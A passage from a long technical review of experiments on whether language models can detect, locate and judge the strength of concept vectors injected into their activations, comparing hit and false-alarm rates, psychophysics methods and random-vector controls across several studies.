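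That rules out a uniform shift but not compression, which predicts little movement on questions near 50%. Answers to questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they shifted more than answers to the detection question. The researchers accept that their controls cannot settle the matter. However, the result from one of their other prompts fits neither a uniform shift nor compression. With a poetic document, the model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection, and injecting a concept lowered that rate.

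### Asking where instead of whether

Godet's later *Introspection via localization* avoids the yes/no format by asking the model where a vector was injected. Godet shows the model five sentences, injects a vector into one of them, and begins the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only has to supply the number. Each trial injects the same vector into each of the five sentences in turn, so a model that always favors one number scores 20%.

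Gemma 3 27B reached 98% at layer 18 of 62, although from only 50 predictions. Across the models he tested, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose above chance at around 1 billion parameters and improved with size. Hahami and colleagues obtained up to 88% with ten sentences, where chance is 10%, using the same Llama model whose yes/no answers had shown no detection. The model evidently had usable information about the injection that its yes/no answers did not reveal.

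A uniform shift in the answers or a loss of confidence cannot produce the right sentence number. But an injection might make its sentence stand out as the answer to almost any question. Godet checked this by asking "Which sentence do you prefer?" and accuracy fell to chance. Another commenter, using Qwen 2.5 14B, asked which sentence was abstract, and the model picked the injected one at least as often as when asked about injected thoughts. Many of Godet's vectors came from pairs like "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. The model could then have picked the injected sentence for that reason, without recognizing an injection. The experimenter also wrote the "yes" that begins the reply, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would report an injection unprompted.

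### Two large models and some absurd questions

*Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), another version of the paper introduced earlier as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, has the most detailed controls for large open models. Detection peaked with injections at layer 30 in both models tested, at 53.9% for Qwen3-235B and 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B. There were no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

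The true false-alarm rate could be above zero even though a small sample contained no false alarms. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on F of 9.5% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama. The limit from Lindsey's 100 control trials is 3%. Even at these limits, the gap between hits and false alarms is large, with an apparent d′ of at least 1.4 for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, taking the peak hit rates at face value. But the control trials repeat a single prompt, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would raise false alarms under other wordings.

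Detection depends heavily on the injection layer. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no detections in 400 trials on the same Llama model, but its author injected at layers 70 to 100, far later than the layer where Lederman and Mahowald found their peak. The author tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's training of Claude, but the success at layer 30 makes that unlikely.

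To test for an answer shift, Lederman and Mahowald first asked 20 plain questions whose correct answer is "no", injecting the ten concepts that each model detected most often. On most questions, the models almost never said "yes". Two exceptions were questions that Qwen wrongly answered "yes" to even without an injection. With injections, it said "yes" to them 54.0% and 51.5% of the time, about what we would expect if the injections made it indecisive. Qwen also claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time, which may be related to its tendency to name "apple" when it guesses wrongly.

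They also checked the logits at each layer. On plain questions that the models answered correctly without an injection, injecting mostly lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no" or left it unchanged. On the question about injected thoughts, the ratio rose sharply, even in trials where the model finally answered "no". Godet and Hahami and colleagues had called for this comparison, and here it supports detection.

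But a plain factual question lacks the setup of the original prompt, which included a researcher, an unusual claim and a reference to 50% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the setup and replaced the claim. In one version, the claim was that the experimenter could give the model hands it could feel. In another, the question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

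| Question to Qwen3-235B during injection | Rate of "yes" | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 53.9% | Best layer (30) |
| Do you have hands you can feel right now? | Up to 29% | Layers 20 to 30 |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | About 16% | Layer 30, where it peaked |
| Plain questions that Qwen answered "no" without an injection, other than the one about fruits | 2.9% or less | All layers and strengths |

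Without an injection, Qwen always gave the right answer about the cow. So an injection makes it more willing to affirm strange claims in this format, and some of its reports of injected thoughts probably have the same cause. Subtracting 16 or 29 from 53.9 would not give the share of reports that come from genuine detection, because the questions may have very different logit differences before any injection. The logit analysis of plain questions does not resolve this problem.

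In the third control, the model read a transcript in which a researcher gives the usual instructions to a fictional AI model, whose only reply is "Ok", and had to judge whether the fictional model had received an injected thought. The experimenters injected the vector into the model reading the transcript. Nothing in the transcript was evidence of an injection, so a high rate of "yes" would have to come from the injection's effect on that model's judgment. For example, steering the model toward "bread" might make a transcript that never mentions bread seem unusual, and the model might treat this as a sign of tampering.

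At later layers, this control erases the effect. In Qwen, reports about the other model rose steeply for injections at layers 65 to 75, and at the highest strengths they became more frequent than the model's reports about itself. At early layers, Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in the other model, with a gap of 51 percentage points at layer 25 and strength 6. In Llama, the gap was at most 15 points, around layer 40.

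Lederman and Mahowald at first interpreted the early gap as evidence that the models have direct access to their internal states, but they later lost confidence in this for reasons they explain in an appendix. The prompt with the transcript was much longer than the original. When they kept the transcript but described it as a conversation with "yourself", Qwen's reports at early layers were about as rare as they had been for the other model. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the prompt's length or format rather than from whose state the question was about.

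They then wrote a short prompt asking Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into "Chat", a separate participant in the conversation. Qwen reported injections in the other party far more often than with the long transcript, though still often significantly less than in itself. They take the remaining difference as some support for direct access, but they tested it only in Qwen, at one injection strength, and with an unfamiliar conversational role.

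### What an answer shift cannot explain

The early-layer reports probably reflect more than a general preference for "yes", even though the argument for direct access fails. Results with the long first-person prompt show that detection is fragile, since the same injection stops producing reports when the format of the question changes. A general shift toward "yes" would depend less on the prompt. The logits on plain questions are also evidence against such a shift, as is a version of the third-person test in which an injection reduced Qwen's rate of "yes" from 58% to 34%. Some of Qwen3-235B's reports at layers 25 to 35 are therefore probably real detection, though fewer than the headline rate suggests. The case for Llama 3.1 405B is weaker because its advantage over the third-person control was small.

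The localization results are the hardest to attribute to a general shift toward "yes". Such a shift does not explain the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B result, because the detection question moved much further than controls that compression should have moved more. In the yes/no tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Small, the shift on factual questions accounts for the whole effect. Lindsey's results for Claude fall in between, because he reported that the control answers did not change but published no logits for them.

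None of the surviving results requires a model to know what the vector represents. A mechanism that registered only how far an activation had rotated could pick out the injected sentence among ten. It could also make "yes" more likely on a question about injections without doing so on an unrelated question about pineapple on pizza. When asked about oceans, it would respond as readily to an injected "masquerades" vector as to an "oceans" vector, as the 14 open models did.

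## How well models report the strength of a perturbation

A mechanism that detects how far an injection has turned an activation should respond more to stronger injections. A model with such a mechanism could judge an injection's strength without any information about its content, as size-only sensing predicts. Several groups have asked models to judge strength. Some open models can do so under the right conditions, but the first widely quoted figure, 70% accuracy, is not evidence of this ability.

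### Methods from psychophysics

Psychologists have studied how people judge weight, loudness and brightness since the nineteenth century, and most of their methods also work on language models. In the simplest method, forced choice, the experimenter hands a person two weights and the person must say which is heavier. A general readiness to say "yes" cannot affect the score, and presenting the weights in both orders cancels out any preference for the first or second. With a model, forced choice shows whether any information about the perturbation's strength reaches the answer.

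A psychometric function plots the share of correct choices against the difference in weight. It is usually an S-shaped curve that rises from chance to nearly 100%. For a model, a gradual rise suggests graded sensitivity, while a sudden jump suggests an all-or-none trigger. The curve for a single concept is more informative than an average across concepts, because sudden jumps at different strengths average out to a smooth curve.

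The just noticeable difference is the difference at which the person is right some fixed share of the time, often 75%. According to Weber's law, it is a constant fraction of the starting level:

ΔI / I = k

Here I is the starting intensity and ΔI is the just noticeable difference. If k is 0.1, a person can barely tell 100 grams from 110, but needs 1,100 grams to notice a change from 1,000. A model that followed the law would distinguish strengths of 2 and 4 as well as it distinguished 4 and 8, because the ratios are the same. That would suggest an internal signal that rises more slowly as strength increases, or one that gets noisier. If the signal rose in a straight line with constant noise, equal differences in strength would be equally easy to detect.

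The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people for numbers instead of choices. In his method, magnitude estimation, a sound that seems twice as loud should get a number twice as large. The ratings often follow a power law:

R = c · Iⁿ

R is the rating, c is a constant that depends on the person's choice of numbers, and n is an exponent that depends on the sense. The exponent is about 1 for the length of a line, lower for brightness, and well above 1 for electric shocks. For a model, the exponent could help identify the signal behind the ratings. When a weak injection is at right angles to the activation, the angle by which the activation turns grows in proportion to the strength, while the gain in length and the fall in cos φ grow with the square of the strength. An exponent near 1 would therefore suggest that the ratings track the angle, and an exponent near 2 would suggest that they track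 the length or cos φ. This inference is shaky, though, because the exponent also reflects how the model uses numbers.

### Where the 70% came from

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Hahami and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B classify injections as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. They reported accuracy of up to 70%, against 25% for guessing.

The experiment used only three strengths, 4, 9 and 16, so at most three of the four answers could be correct. The 70% accuracy comes from a single setting in which the strength was always 9 and the correct answer was always "moderate". A model that always answered "moderate" would score 100% there without sensing anything. Comparing the result with the 25% chance rate is misleading, because a model that gives one answer most of the time can score far above or far below 25% at any one strength.

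Over all settings, the success rate was 18.3%, which is below chance. Incoherent answers counted as failures, so the low rate doesn't show that the model was insensitive to strength. A model that guessed evenly among the four classes and produced garbled text 27% of the time would score about 18.3%, and so would a model that was coherent half of the time and classified 37% of injections correctly when it was coherent.

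A confusion matrix would have helped distinguish these cases. It lists how often the model gave each answer at each true strength. The two invented models below both score 70% at a strength of 9.

| Injected strength | Model with a favorite answer | Model that senses strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% weak, 70% moderate, 15% strong | 75% weak, 20% moderate, 5% strong |
| 9 | 15% weak, 70% moderate, 15% strong | 15% weak, 70% moderate, 15% strong |
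| 16 | 15% weak, 70% moderate, 15% strong | 5% weak, 20% moderate, 75% strong |

The first model's answers are the same in every row, so they carry no information about strength. The second model gives higher answers as the strength rises, and its mistakes are mostly off by one class. Adding a column for incoherent answers to the matrix would also separate trials where the model misjudged the strength from trials where it gave no usable answer.

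### Comparing two injections

The March 2026 version replaced this test with the forced choice, in which the model has to say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Hahami and colleagues tested 15 layers and four pairs of strengths, using ten concepts and 30 pairs of sentences for each combination of layer and strengths. They swapped the strengths halfway through each trial, giving 600 answers per combination. To score an answer, they compared the logits for "1" and "2" after subtracting the model's preference without any injection.

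For injections at layer 3, the model chose correctly 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% of the time when they were 2 and 6. At layers 15 to 30, its accuracy averaged 47%, which the paper treats as chance.

This is much better evidence than the four-class result, because a model that always gave the same answer would score exactly 50%. But the model might not have been judging strength in particular, since it might pick the heavily perturbed sentence in answer to many questions. Hahami and colleagues report no control for this like the one in Godet's localization test.

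A standard formula converts accuracy in a forced choice to d′. The model has to compare two noisy signals, and the difference between them is √2 times as noisy as either one, so

d′ = √2 · z(P)

where P is the share of correct choices. For 83%, z is 0.954 and d′ is about 1.35. For 73%, d′ is about 0.87.

Converting 83% accuracy to a d′ of 1.35 assumes that the model is equally accurate on all ten concepts. The model would also average 83% if it were perfect on two thirds of the concepts and guessed on the rest, but then a d′ of 1.35 would be wrong for every concept. Something like this may have happened, because accuracy in the localization test varied widely between concepts.

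### Does the pattern fit Weber's law?

Weber's law predicts that 2 and 6 are easier to tell apart than 3 and 7, because both pairs differ by 4 but 6 is three times 2, while 7 is only 2.3 times 3. In the results, 3 and 7 were the easier pair. A linear signal with constant noise doesn't fit the results either, because it would make the two pairs equally easy.

The order does fit a signal that rises more steeply at higher strengths, for example because strengths of 2 or less barely change it. For weak injections, the fall in cos φ also steepens in this way, but not by enough. It grows with the square of the strength, so the gap between strengths 3 and 7 would be 49 − 9 = 40 units and the gap between 2 and 6 would be 36 − 4 = 32. With constant noise, d′ should be 25% higher for the first pair, but it was about 56% higher.

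Hahami and colleagues also tested strengths of 4 and 8, which should have been even easier to compare if the signal kept getting steeper, but no pair at any layer scored above 83%. Presumably the signal levels off, or the stronger injections begin to interfere with the model's ability to answer. Two pairs at one layer are too few to establish or rule out a law.

The model's sensitivity to differences in strength appears coarse. If d′ is proportional to the difference in strength, the just noticeable difference at layer 3 is about 2.8 for a starting strength of 3 and about 4.4 for a starting strength of 2. The stronger injection must therefore be about two to three times as strong as the weaker one before the model picks it 75% of the time. By comparison, people can notice a change of a few percent in a lifted weight.

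Unpublished data from *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, by three of the same researchers, may allow a better test of Weber's law. The paper compares strengths of 1 and 5, 2 and 10, and 10 and 50. The ratio is 5 each time, so the law predicts equal accuracy for all three pairs. The main results combine the pairs, but the accuracy for each pair would show whether the prediction holds.

Accuracy depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. The untrained Llama 8B model compared strengths with 100% accuracy at its best layer and strength, but averaged 44.1% over all settings. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, averaged only 30.2%. These averages are surprisingly low, because even a model that always answered "1" should score 50% once the strengths are swapped. Perhaps these models often choose the weaker injection, which could happen if a strong one makes a sentence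 unreadable. Alternatively, a trial may count as correct only if both answers are right, in which case guessing would give 25%.

Larger models scored higher at their best settings. Three Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters peaked at about 85%, 90% and 95% when the injected concepts were abstract. Training the smallest Llama model only to locate injections, with its own perturbed activations as examples, raised its average score on the strength comparison from 30.2% to 47.8%. The score rose to 52.2% when the training also required the model to name the concept. Locating an injection and judging its strength may therefore rely partly on the same signal, although training could also have improved how the model handles questions in this format.

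### Finding one injection among ten sentences

Localization, which means identifying the sentence that received an injection, can be treated as an extreme strength comparison, with one sentence at full strength and all the others at zero. In Hahami and colleagues' test with ten sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection.

The model's best score, 88%, came with injections of strength 5 at layer 2. It scored 76% at layer 3 with the same strength and 65% at layer 4 with a strength of 8. From layer 11 on, it scored at or below chance. Some vectors were easier to locate. The model located "Origami" at layer 0 and "Illusions" at layer 1 with 100% accuracy at a strength of only 2.

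The researchers tried strengths up to 20, but none beat the 88% they got with a strength of 5. An ideal sensor of injection size would improve, or at least stay at its maximum, as the injection grew. The model must therefore lose some of this ability at high strengths, probably because the injection disrupts the processing it needs to answer.

Assuming, as is usual, that noise is equal and independent for each sentence, 76% correct among ten alternatives corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3. Comparing strengths of 3 and 7 at the same layer gave a d′ of 1.35. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to distinguish an injection from no injection more easily than a strong injection from a weaker one.

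Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with nine sentences in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, where chance was 11.1%. OLMo 3 32B, an open model that had not been trained to follow instructions, scored 89.6%. They injected at layer 0 and made the added vector four times as long as a typical activation there. Half of the trials used concept vectors and half used random directions. They report one score for both, but even if the model got every concept trial right, it must have located the random vectors at least 79.2% of the time. A vector that represents nothing can therefore be easy to find if it is long enough.

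Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to read the injected sentence's number from the model's activation at the last token, and it was 99.1% accurate. On an early checkpoint of the same model, after 8.4 billion tokens of training, the classifier was already 98.3% accurate, while the model's own answers were at chance. On a network with random weights, it reached 37.2%. Some information about the injection's location therefore reaches the last token with little or no training, but the model only later learns to use it in its answers.

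### Why the layers disagree

The December and March versions of the Llama study disagree about which layers support judgments of strength. The March results are more trustworthy here too. In the four-class test, a layer could score high simply because the model answered "moderate" there by default, so the highest-scoring layer was not necessarily the most sensitive.

The coherence requirement could also have shifted the apparent best layer. A vector of fixed length usually changes the direction of early activations more than late ones, so it may garble the text more often when added early. The December scoring counted garbled text as a failure, which penalized early injections. The March scoring used only the logits for two digits, so a model could be correct even if it could no longer write a sensible sentence.

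The same difference in relative size could explain some of the failure at later layers in the March version. Rubin and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling their vectors to the typical activation norm at each layer. At a relative strength of 4, OLMo's accuracy still fell from 89.6% for injections at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6 of 64, so unequal relative size cannot explain that drop. However, they chose this strength because it worked best at layer 0, and another might work better at layer 6. The decline also isn't universal, since Gemma 3 27B did very well in Godet's test with injections more than a quarter of the way through the network.

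### Learning a scale from examples

A model may be sensitive to the strength of a perturbation without using a word like "moderate" the way an experimenter does. One experiment therefore gave five open-weight models labeled examples of low, medium and high strength in the prompt. Each example had a phrase such as "On the low-medium-high scale, this is", with a perturbation injected at its tokens, followed by the correct label. The model then had to label a new injection. Random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

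Accuracy rose with the number of examples. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B reached nearly perfect accuracy, Qwen3-8B improved less steadily, and two OLMo models stayed less accurate. These are best-case results because the researchers set the three strengths for each model around the value that gave the highest accuracy on this task.

The researchers then kept the same three strengths in the examples but tested the models on strengths between and beyond them. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B answered "low" for the weakest injections, "medium" for a middle range, and "high" for the strongest. The other three models did not generalize. The two successful models had evidently learned something more general than three separate cases, although they could have produced the same pattern by matching each new injection to the most similar example.

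The tested concepts probably didn't appear in the examples, but the description of the strength experiment doesn't confirm this. If a concept appeared in both, the model could compare the new activation with earlier ones along the same direction, without needing a sense of strength that applied to other concepts. In a parallel experiment on layers, the researchers state that the tested concept never appeared in the examples. For strength, they say only that the test injection was held out. Their sample prompt uses "cat" and "dog" in the examples and "elephant" in the test, but "elephant" isn't in their list of 62 concepts, so the prompt may be only an illustration.

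If the concepts were new, the result is evidence about the mechanism. The researchers made each concept vector by subtracting the average activation for all the other concepts. Before rescaling, these vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all point in roughly the same direction. A single neuron that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries therefore could not respond more strongly to all of them as the strength rose. The model would need many such neurons, each sensitive to different concepts, or a signal that depends on how far the activation turns, regardless of direction.

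The unit of strength complicates this interpretation because strength was measured relative to each concept's own limit for arithmetic, so a "medium" injection of one concept could add a longer vector than a "high" injection of another. If the limits differed much between concepts, a model that sensed only length would have made many mistakes, and near-perfect accuracy would suggest that it sensed something closer to disruption. If the limits were similar, the experiment cannot show whether the model sensed length or disruption.

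In the experiment on layers, the models learned to identify whether an injection came early, in the middle, or late in the network. All five did better than chance, and Qwen3-32B's best accuracy was perfect. The researchers held the nominal injection strength fixed for each model, so the models could not have used it to identify the layer. But the same nominal strength may disrupt different layers by different amounts, so the result does not prove that the models used anything other than the size of the disruption.

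### Reading the size of ordinary activity

The size of an activation along a given direction also varies without any injection. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can report this natural variation. It adapts neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it.

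They took first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behavior and ran them through the model. For each sentence, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens and measured how far the average extended along a chosen direction:

a = w · h̄

Here h̄ is the average activation and w is the direction. A sentence got the label 1 if a was above the median for that direction and 0 otherwise. The researchers put up to 256 labeled sentences in the prompt, told the model that the labels were scores of its brain's activation, and asked for the label of a new sentence.

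Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. It did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. The other directions were principal components, and the model did better on those that capture more of the variation between sentences. On every direction, it did much worse than a linear classifier with full access to its activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

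The task provides little evidence about graded reports because the labels are mostly binary. The researchers also used eight levels, but their detailed results for these come from a different task, in which the model had to change its activations instead of reporting them.

A more serious problem is that the sentence largely determines the activation, so a model can learn that the label 1 goes with descriptions of cheating and then classify new sentences by reading them. Singh and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways. For labels based on principal components, they trained linear classifiers on the input embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers did about as well as the model. For labels based on morality, they shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction, which made it well defined but unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy then fell close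 to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

The classifier result shows only that the model could have done the task from the text. The shuffled labels are a stricter test, but a direction fitted to them may also capture little of the variation between sentences, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models have more difficulty reporting such directions. A model that could monitor only a few prominent directions in its activations would therefore fail this test too. Still, the model could have produced all the original results without access to its activations.

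The control tasks have a similar weakness. Ji-An and colleagues asked models to push their activations toward one label, and the effect was largest when the models wrote their own sentences. A model can then shift its activations by making the sentence more moral or less moral. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller but did not disappear. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which adapts the same technique, objects that these experiments do not ensure that the model has privileged access to the activity it is supposed to control.

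In their injection experiments, Hahami and colleagues change the strength of the injection while the text stays the same, so the model cannot get the answer from the words. But injection puts the model in a state that it might never reach in normal use. Success at judging the strength of injections therefore doesn't show that a model can judge the strength of its ordinary activations.

### Would a random vector get the same rating?

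The Llama comparisons and the low-medium-high experiment used concept vectors. They show that a model can distinguish larger from smaller amounts of a concept vector, but not whether it would give the same rating to a random vector of the same length. Size-only sensing predicts that it would, but direction-selective detection does not.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this question. Researchers would inject concept vectors and random vectors over the same range of lengths, ask the model to rate the strength of each injection as a number, and compare how the ratings change with length for the two types of vector. Some existing studies come close.

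Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added random noise with no preferred direction to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer while a model read a target sentence. They then asked the model whether a perturbation had been applied. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Without noise, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level at which the models could still answer easy comprehension questions, most answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time. In five models, the rate of "yes" answers rose with the noise level along a roughly S-shaped curve.

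These curves are true psychometric functions, and they show that detection can increase with a perturbation's size even when the perturbation doesn't represent anything. But the models gave only yes-or-no answers. A model with a noisy signal and a fixed threshold would answer "yes" more often as the noise grew, even if it could not report how strong the noise was. Fornasiere and colleagues also perturbed every layer at once, so their curves cannot be compared directly with those for a single vector added at a single layer.

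In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) combined numerical ratings with random directions, but they asked about mood. They had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, while steering each model along the direction for that state. Depending on the state, the average rating was 0.9 to 2.1 points higher when they steered toward it than when they steered away from it.

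In the two smallest Llama models, they repeated this with 20 random directions of the same length. The intended direction had a larger effect than all 20 random ones in four of the eight combinations of model and state. In the other four, at least one random direction moved the rating as much or more. Length alone therefore does not explain the strongest effects. However, the models were rating states such as happiness, not the strength of the injection. A model steered toward happiness could give a higher number because happy text has become more likely, without sensing that anything has been added.

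A direct test would also need a criterion for treating vectors as equally strong. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of whether models report injected pain states, rescales its random vectors until they change the model's next-word probabilities by the same average amount as the pain vector, to within 3%, rather than matching them by length. This implements Ferrara's proposal to compare equally disruptive vectors.

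A strength-rating experiment could match vectors by length in one comparison and by how much they disrupt the output in another. If vectors of equal length got similar ratings even when some disrupted the output more than others, the ratings would reflect something close to size. If ratings agreed only for equally disruptive vectors, they would reflect the perturbation's effect on the model's own processing. If random vectors got lower ratings in both comparisons, neither size nor overall disruption could explain the ratings.

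## Random, orthogonal and reversed directions of the same size

Nobody has compared strength ratings for concept vectors and random vectors, but several groups have run a simpler test. They inject a random vector of the same length as the concept vector and check whether the model still reports an injection. If models sensed only the size of a perturbation, they would report both equally often. They report a single random vector far less often, which counts against this hypothesis. But some models report random noise in other experiments, so the result also depends on how the noise enters the model and which answers the prompt allows.

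### Why a random vector misses most of what a network reads

To make a norm-matched control, the experimenter draws every entry of a vector from the same bell curve, so every direction is equally likely. They then rescale the vector to the concept vector's length and inject it at the same layer and tokens, with the same prompt.

Such a vector is almost at right angles to any direction the network reads. Suppose a neuron reads the stream along a direction w of length one, and choose the coordinate axes so that the first one points along w. The cosine between w and a random vector u of length one is then just u's first entry. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

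|cos(u, w)| ≈ 1/√d

For 4,096 dimensions this gives the 1/64 mentioned earlier, or about 0.016. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses the same rule to set a chance level of 0.02 for a model with 2,304 dimensions, and treats a cosine of 0.12 as small but reproducible.

A random vector of length 10 changes the neuron's total by only about 0.16, because its length is spread over thousands of directions. A concept vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.3 changes the total by 3. If the neuron fires when its total exceeds 1, it responds to the concept vector and almost never to random ones.

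Concept vectors are much more concentrated than random vectors. Macar and colleagues compared 500 concept vectors from Gemma-3-27B, each with 5,376 entries. The cosines between pairs had a standard deviation of 0.28, about twenty times that of random vectors and roughly that of vectors confined to 13 dimensions. A random vector of length 100 has a component of length only about 5 in any given set of 13 dimensions.

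A detector that responds mainly to the directions in which concepts vary would therefore miss most random vectors, even if it had no information about what the concepts mean.

### Random and reversed vectors in Claude

Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. With concept vectors at strength 2, it passed about 20% of trials. To pass, it also had to name the concept correctly, and a random vector has no concept to name, so the gap in detection alone was wider than 20% versus 9%.

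Claude made nine reports in 100 trials with injected random vectors and none in 100 control trials. If random vectors had no effect, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Claude therefore seems weakly sensitive to random directions, at least when the vectors are long.

Lindsey also injected concept vectors with their signs reversed. The vector for "bread", for example, is "bread" minus an average over other words, so the reversed vector is that average minus "bread", which has no obvious meaning. At strength 4, reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals. For both random and reversed vectors, the words the model claimed to notice included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania" and followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words, although it may have genuinely detected the injections.

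The reversed vector is a stricter control than a random vector of the same length because it also lies in the few dimensions where concept vectors are concentrated. If Claude reports it about as readily as the original, the report does not require a vector that points toward a recognizable concept. However, unless the concept vector is at right angles to the activation, adding it and subtracting it produce activations of different lengths.

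### Noise in the first message, question in the second

*Latent Introspection* also has a noise control. To get a concept vector, the researchers compare activations for "Please talk about bread." and "Please talk about anything.", using many different openings for the reply, and take the main direction of the difference. They add this vector at layers 21 to 42 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processes a fixed first message and a fixed reply, then remove it before they ask the question.

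The researchers keep the keys and values that the model stored for each token during the injection, which attention later retrieves. They then add a second message with the question, start the model's answer with "The answer is", and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

The experiment crossed four descriptions of the intervention with six background documents. One description is correct, one wrongly refers to altered weights, one refers vaguely to making a concept more salient, and one refers poetically to echoes. The noise control used a random direction for each of nine concepts and ten seeds, rescaled to the concept vector's length at each layer. Averaged over 16 combinations of description and document, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points, and noise raised it by 0.24 points.

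With the vague description and a poetic document, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 10.9 points and concept vectors raised it by 45.1. The question in that combination was "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", so a "yes" need not mean that the model had detected an injection. This combination contributes about 0.7 points to the average for noise over all 16, so noise must have lowered the probability of "yes" by about 0.5 points on average in the other 15.

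As with the factual control questions, small effects near zero are hard to see in percentage points, so noise could have shifted the logits on some prompts without visibly changing the average. But the same limitation applies to concept vectors, which still had a large effect. In this model, noise and concept vectors of the same length clearly differ in their effects.

### Ten positions and the option of answering "none"

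Zou and colleagues ask a model to name which of ten tokens, labeled 0 to 9, received an injection, or to answer "none". They explain in the prompt that a researcher may inject a pattern corresponding to a concept.

Zou and colleagues tested three small instruction-tuned models, using a separate set of prompts to choose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors. The random control used the same layer and strength, with 600 random directions injected at all ten positions in 30 prompts, or 180,000 trials per model. The table gives the results for ordered digit labels. The turn is calculated for a vector at right angles to the activation.

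| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection layer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Added length, in multiples of the activation's length | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Turn of the activation | 72° | 81° | 79° |
| Concept vector located correctly | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Random vector located correctly | 0.84% | 6.71% | 0.00% |
| Any position named, random vector | 3.4% | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| Any position named, no injection | 3.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

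The researchers repeated the concept test with letters and number words in place of digits, and with each of the three kinds of label in shuffled order. Average accuracy over the six versions, including the original, was 54.5% for Qwen, 44.3% for Llama and 66.0% for Gemma. Llama's results are the least reliable because, with shuffled digits, it named a position on 26 of 30 prompts that had no injection.

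These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models sense only the size of a perturbation. The random vectors were three to six times as long as the activations, so adding them nearly replaced the activations' original direction. A mechanism that measured this change in direction would have received an almost maximal signal. Yet the models named a position about as often as they did without an injection, or slightly less often.

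The 10% chance level is misleading here because it applies only if the model always names a position, and these models mostly answered "none". When they did name a position on a random-vector trial, Qwen was right about 25% of the time and Llama 27%. Both figures would be 10% if the injection had no influence on which position they named, so some information about the noise seems to have affected the answers.

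Adding a random vector at a token apparently made Gemma less likely to name that token. Gemma named a position on roughly 8,300 random-vector trials and was right on practically none of them, whereas blind guessing would have been right on about 830.

Zou and colleagues' data support the claim that the mechanism responds to some directions and not to others. This is narrower than their conclusion that it responds to what was injected, and not merely to the presence of an injection.

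The researchers also screened the concept vectors but not the random directions. They tested the eligible English words in each model's vocabulary, kept the best 3,000, tested those again and kept the best 300, then used 100 of these in the final test. The table therefore compares the most easily located concepts with ordinary random vectors, which exaggerates the gap between concepts and noise in general. Qwen's 0.84% is also an average, so it could mean that every random direction almost always failed, or that 5 of the 600 always succeeded.

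The screening also provides a better comparison, using 100 words drawn from the bottom 300 of the 3,000 finalists. The researchers injected these words' vectors at the same layer and relative length. The models located these vectors less accurately, even though each one represented a real word, so neither length nor meaning is enough to make a vector easy to locate. In the attention heads that control reporting, the two groups differed less in the size of the change than in how well the heads were aligned with it.

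Another control tested whether the models were just looking for a word that didn't belong. Without injecting anything, Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten tokens with the concept's word or with a random word. Across all models and labels, the models named the replaced position on 1.0% to 10.7% of trials with concept words and 0.9% to 11.1% with random words. So reading "bread" in the list does not have the same effect as receiving a "bread" vector. But the researchers had grouped the ten tokens by how often the model tended to pick them, not by topic, so a new word might not have stood out much.

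### Splitting a concept vector into two parts

A simple direction-selective detector could respond to a single direction that some concept vectors share. Macar and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-27B by injecting 500 concept vectors at layer 37 and strength 4, with 100 trials each. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. They classed a concept as detected if its detection rate was at least 32%, which gave 242 detected and 258 undetected concepts.

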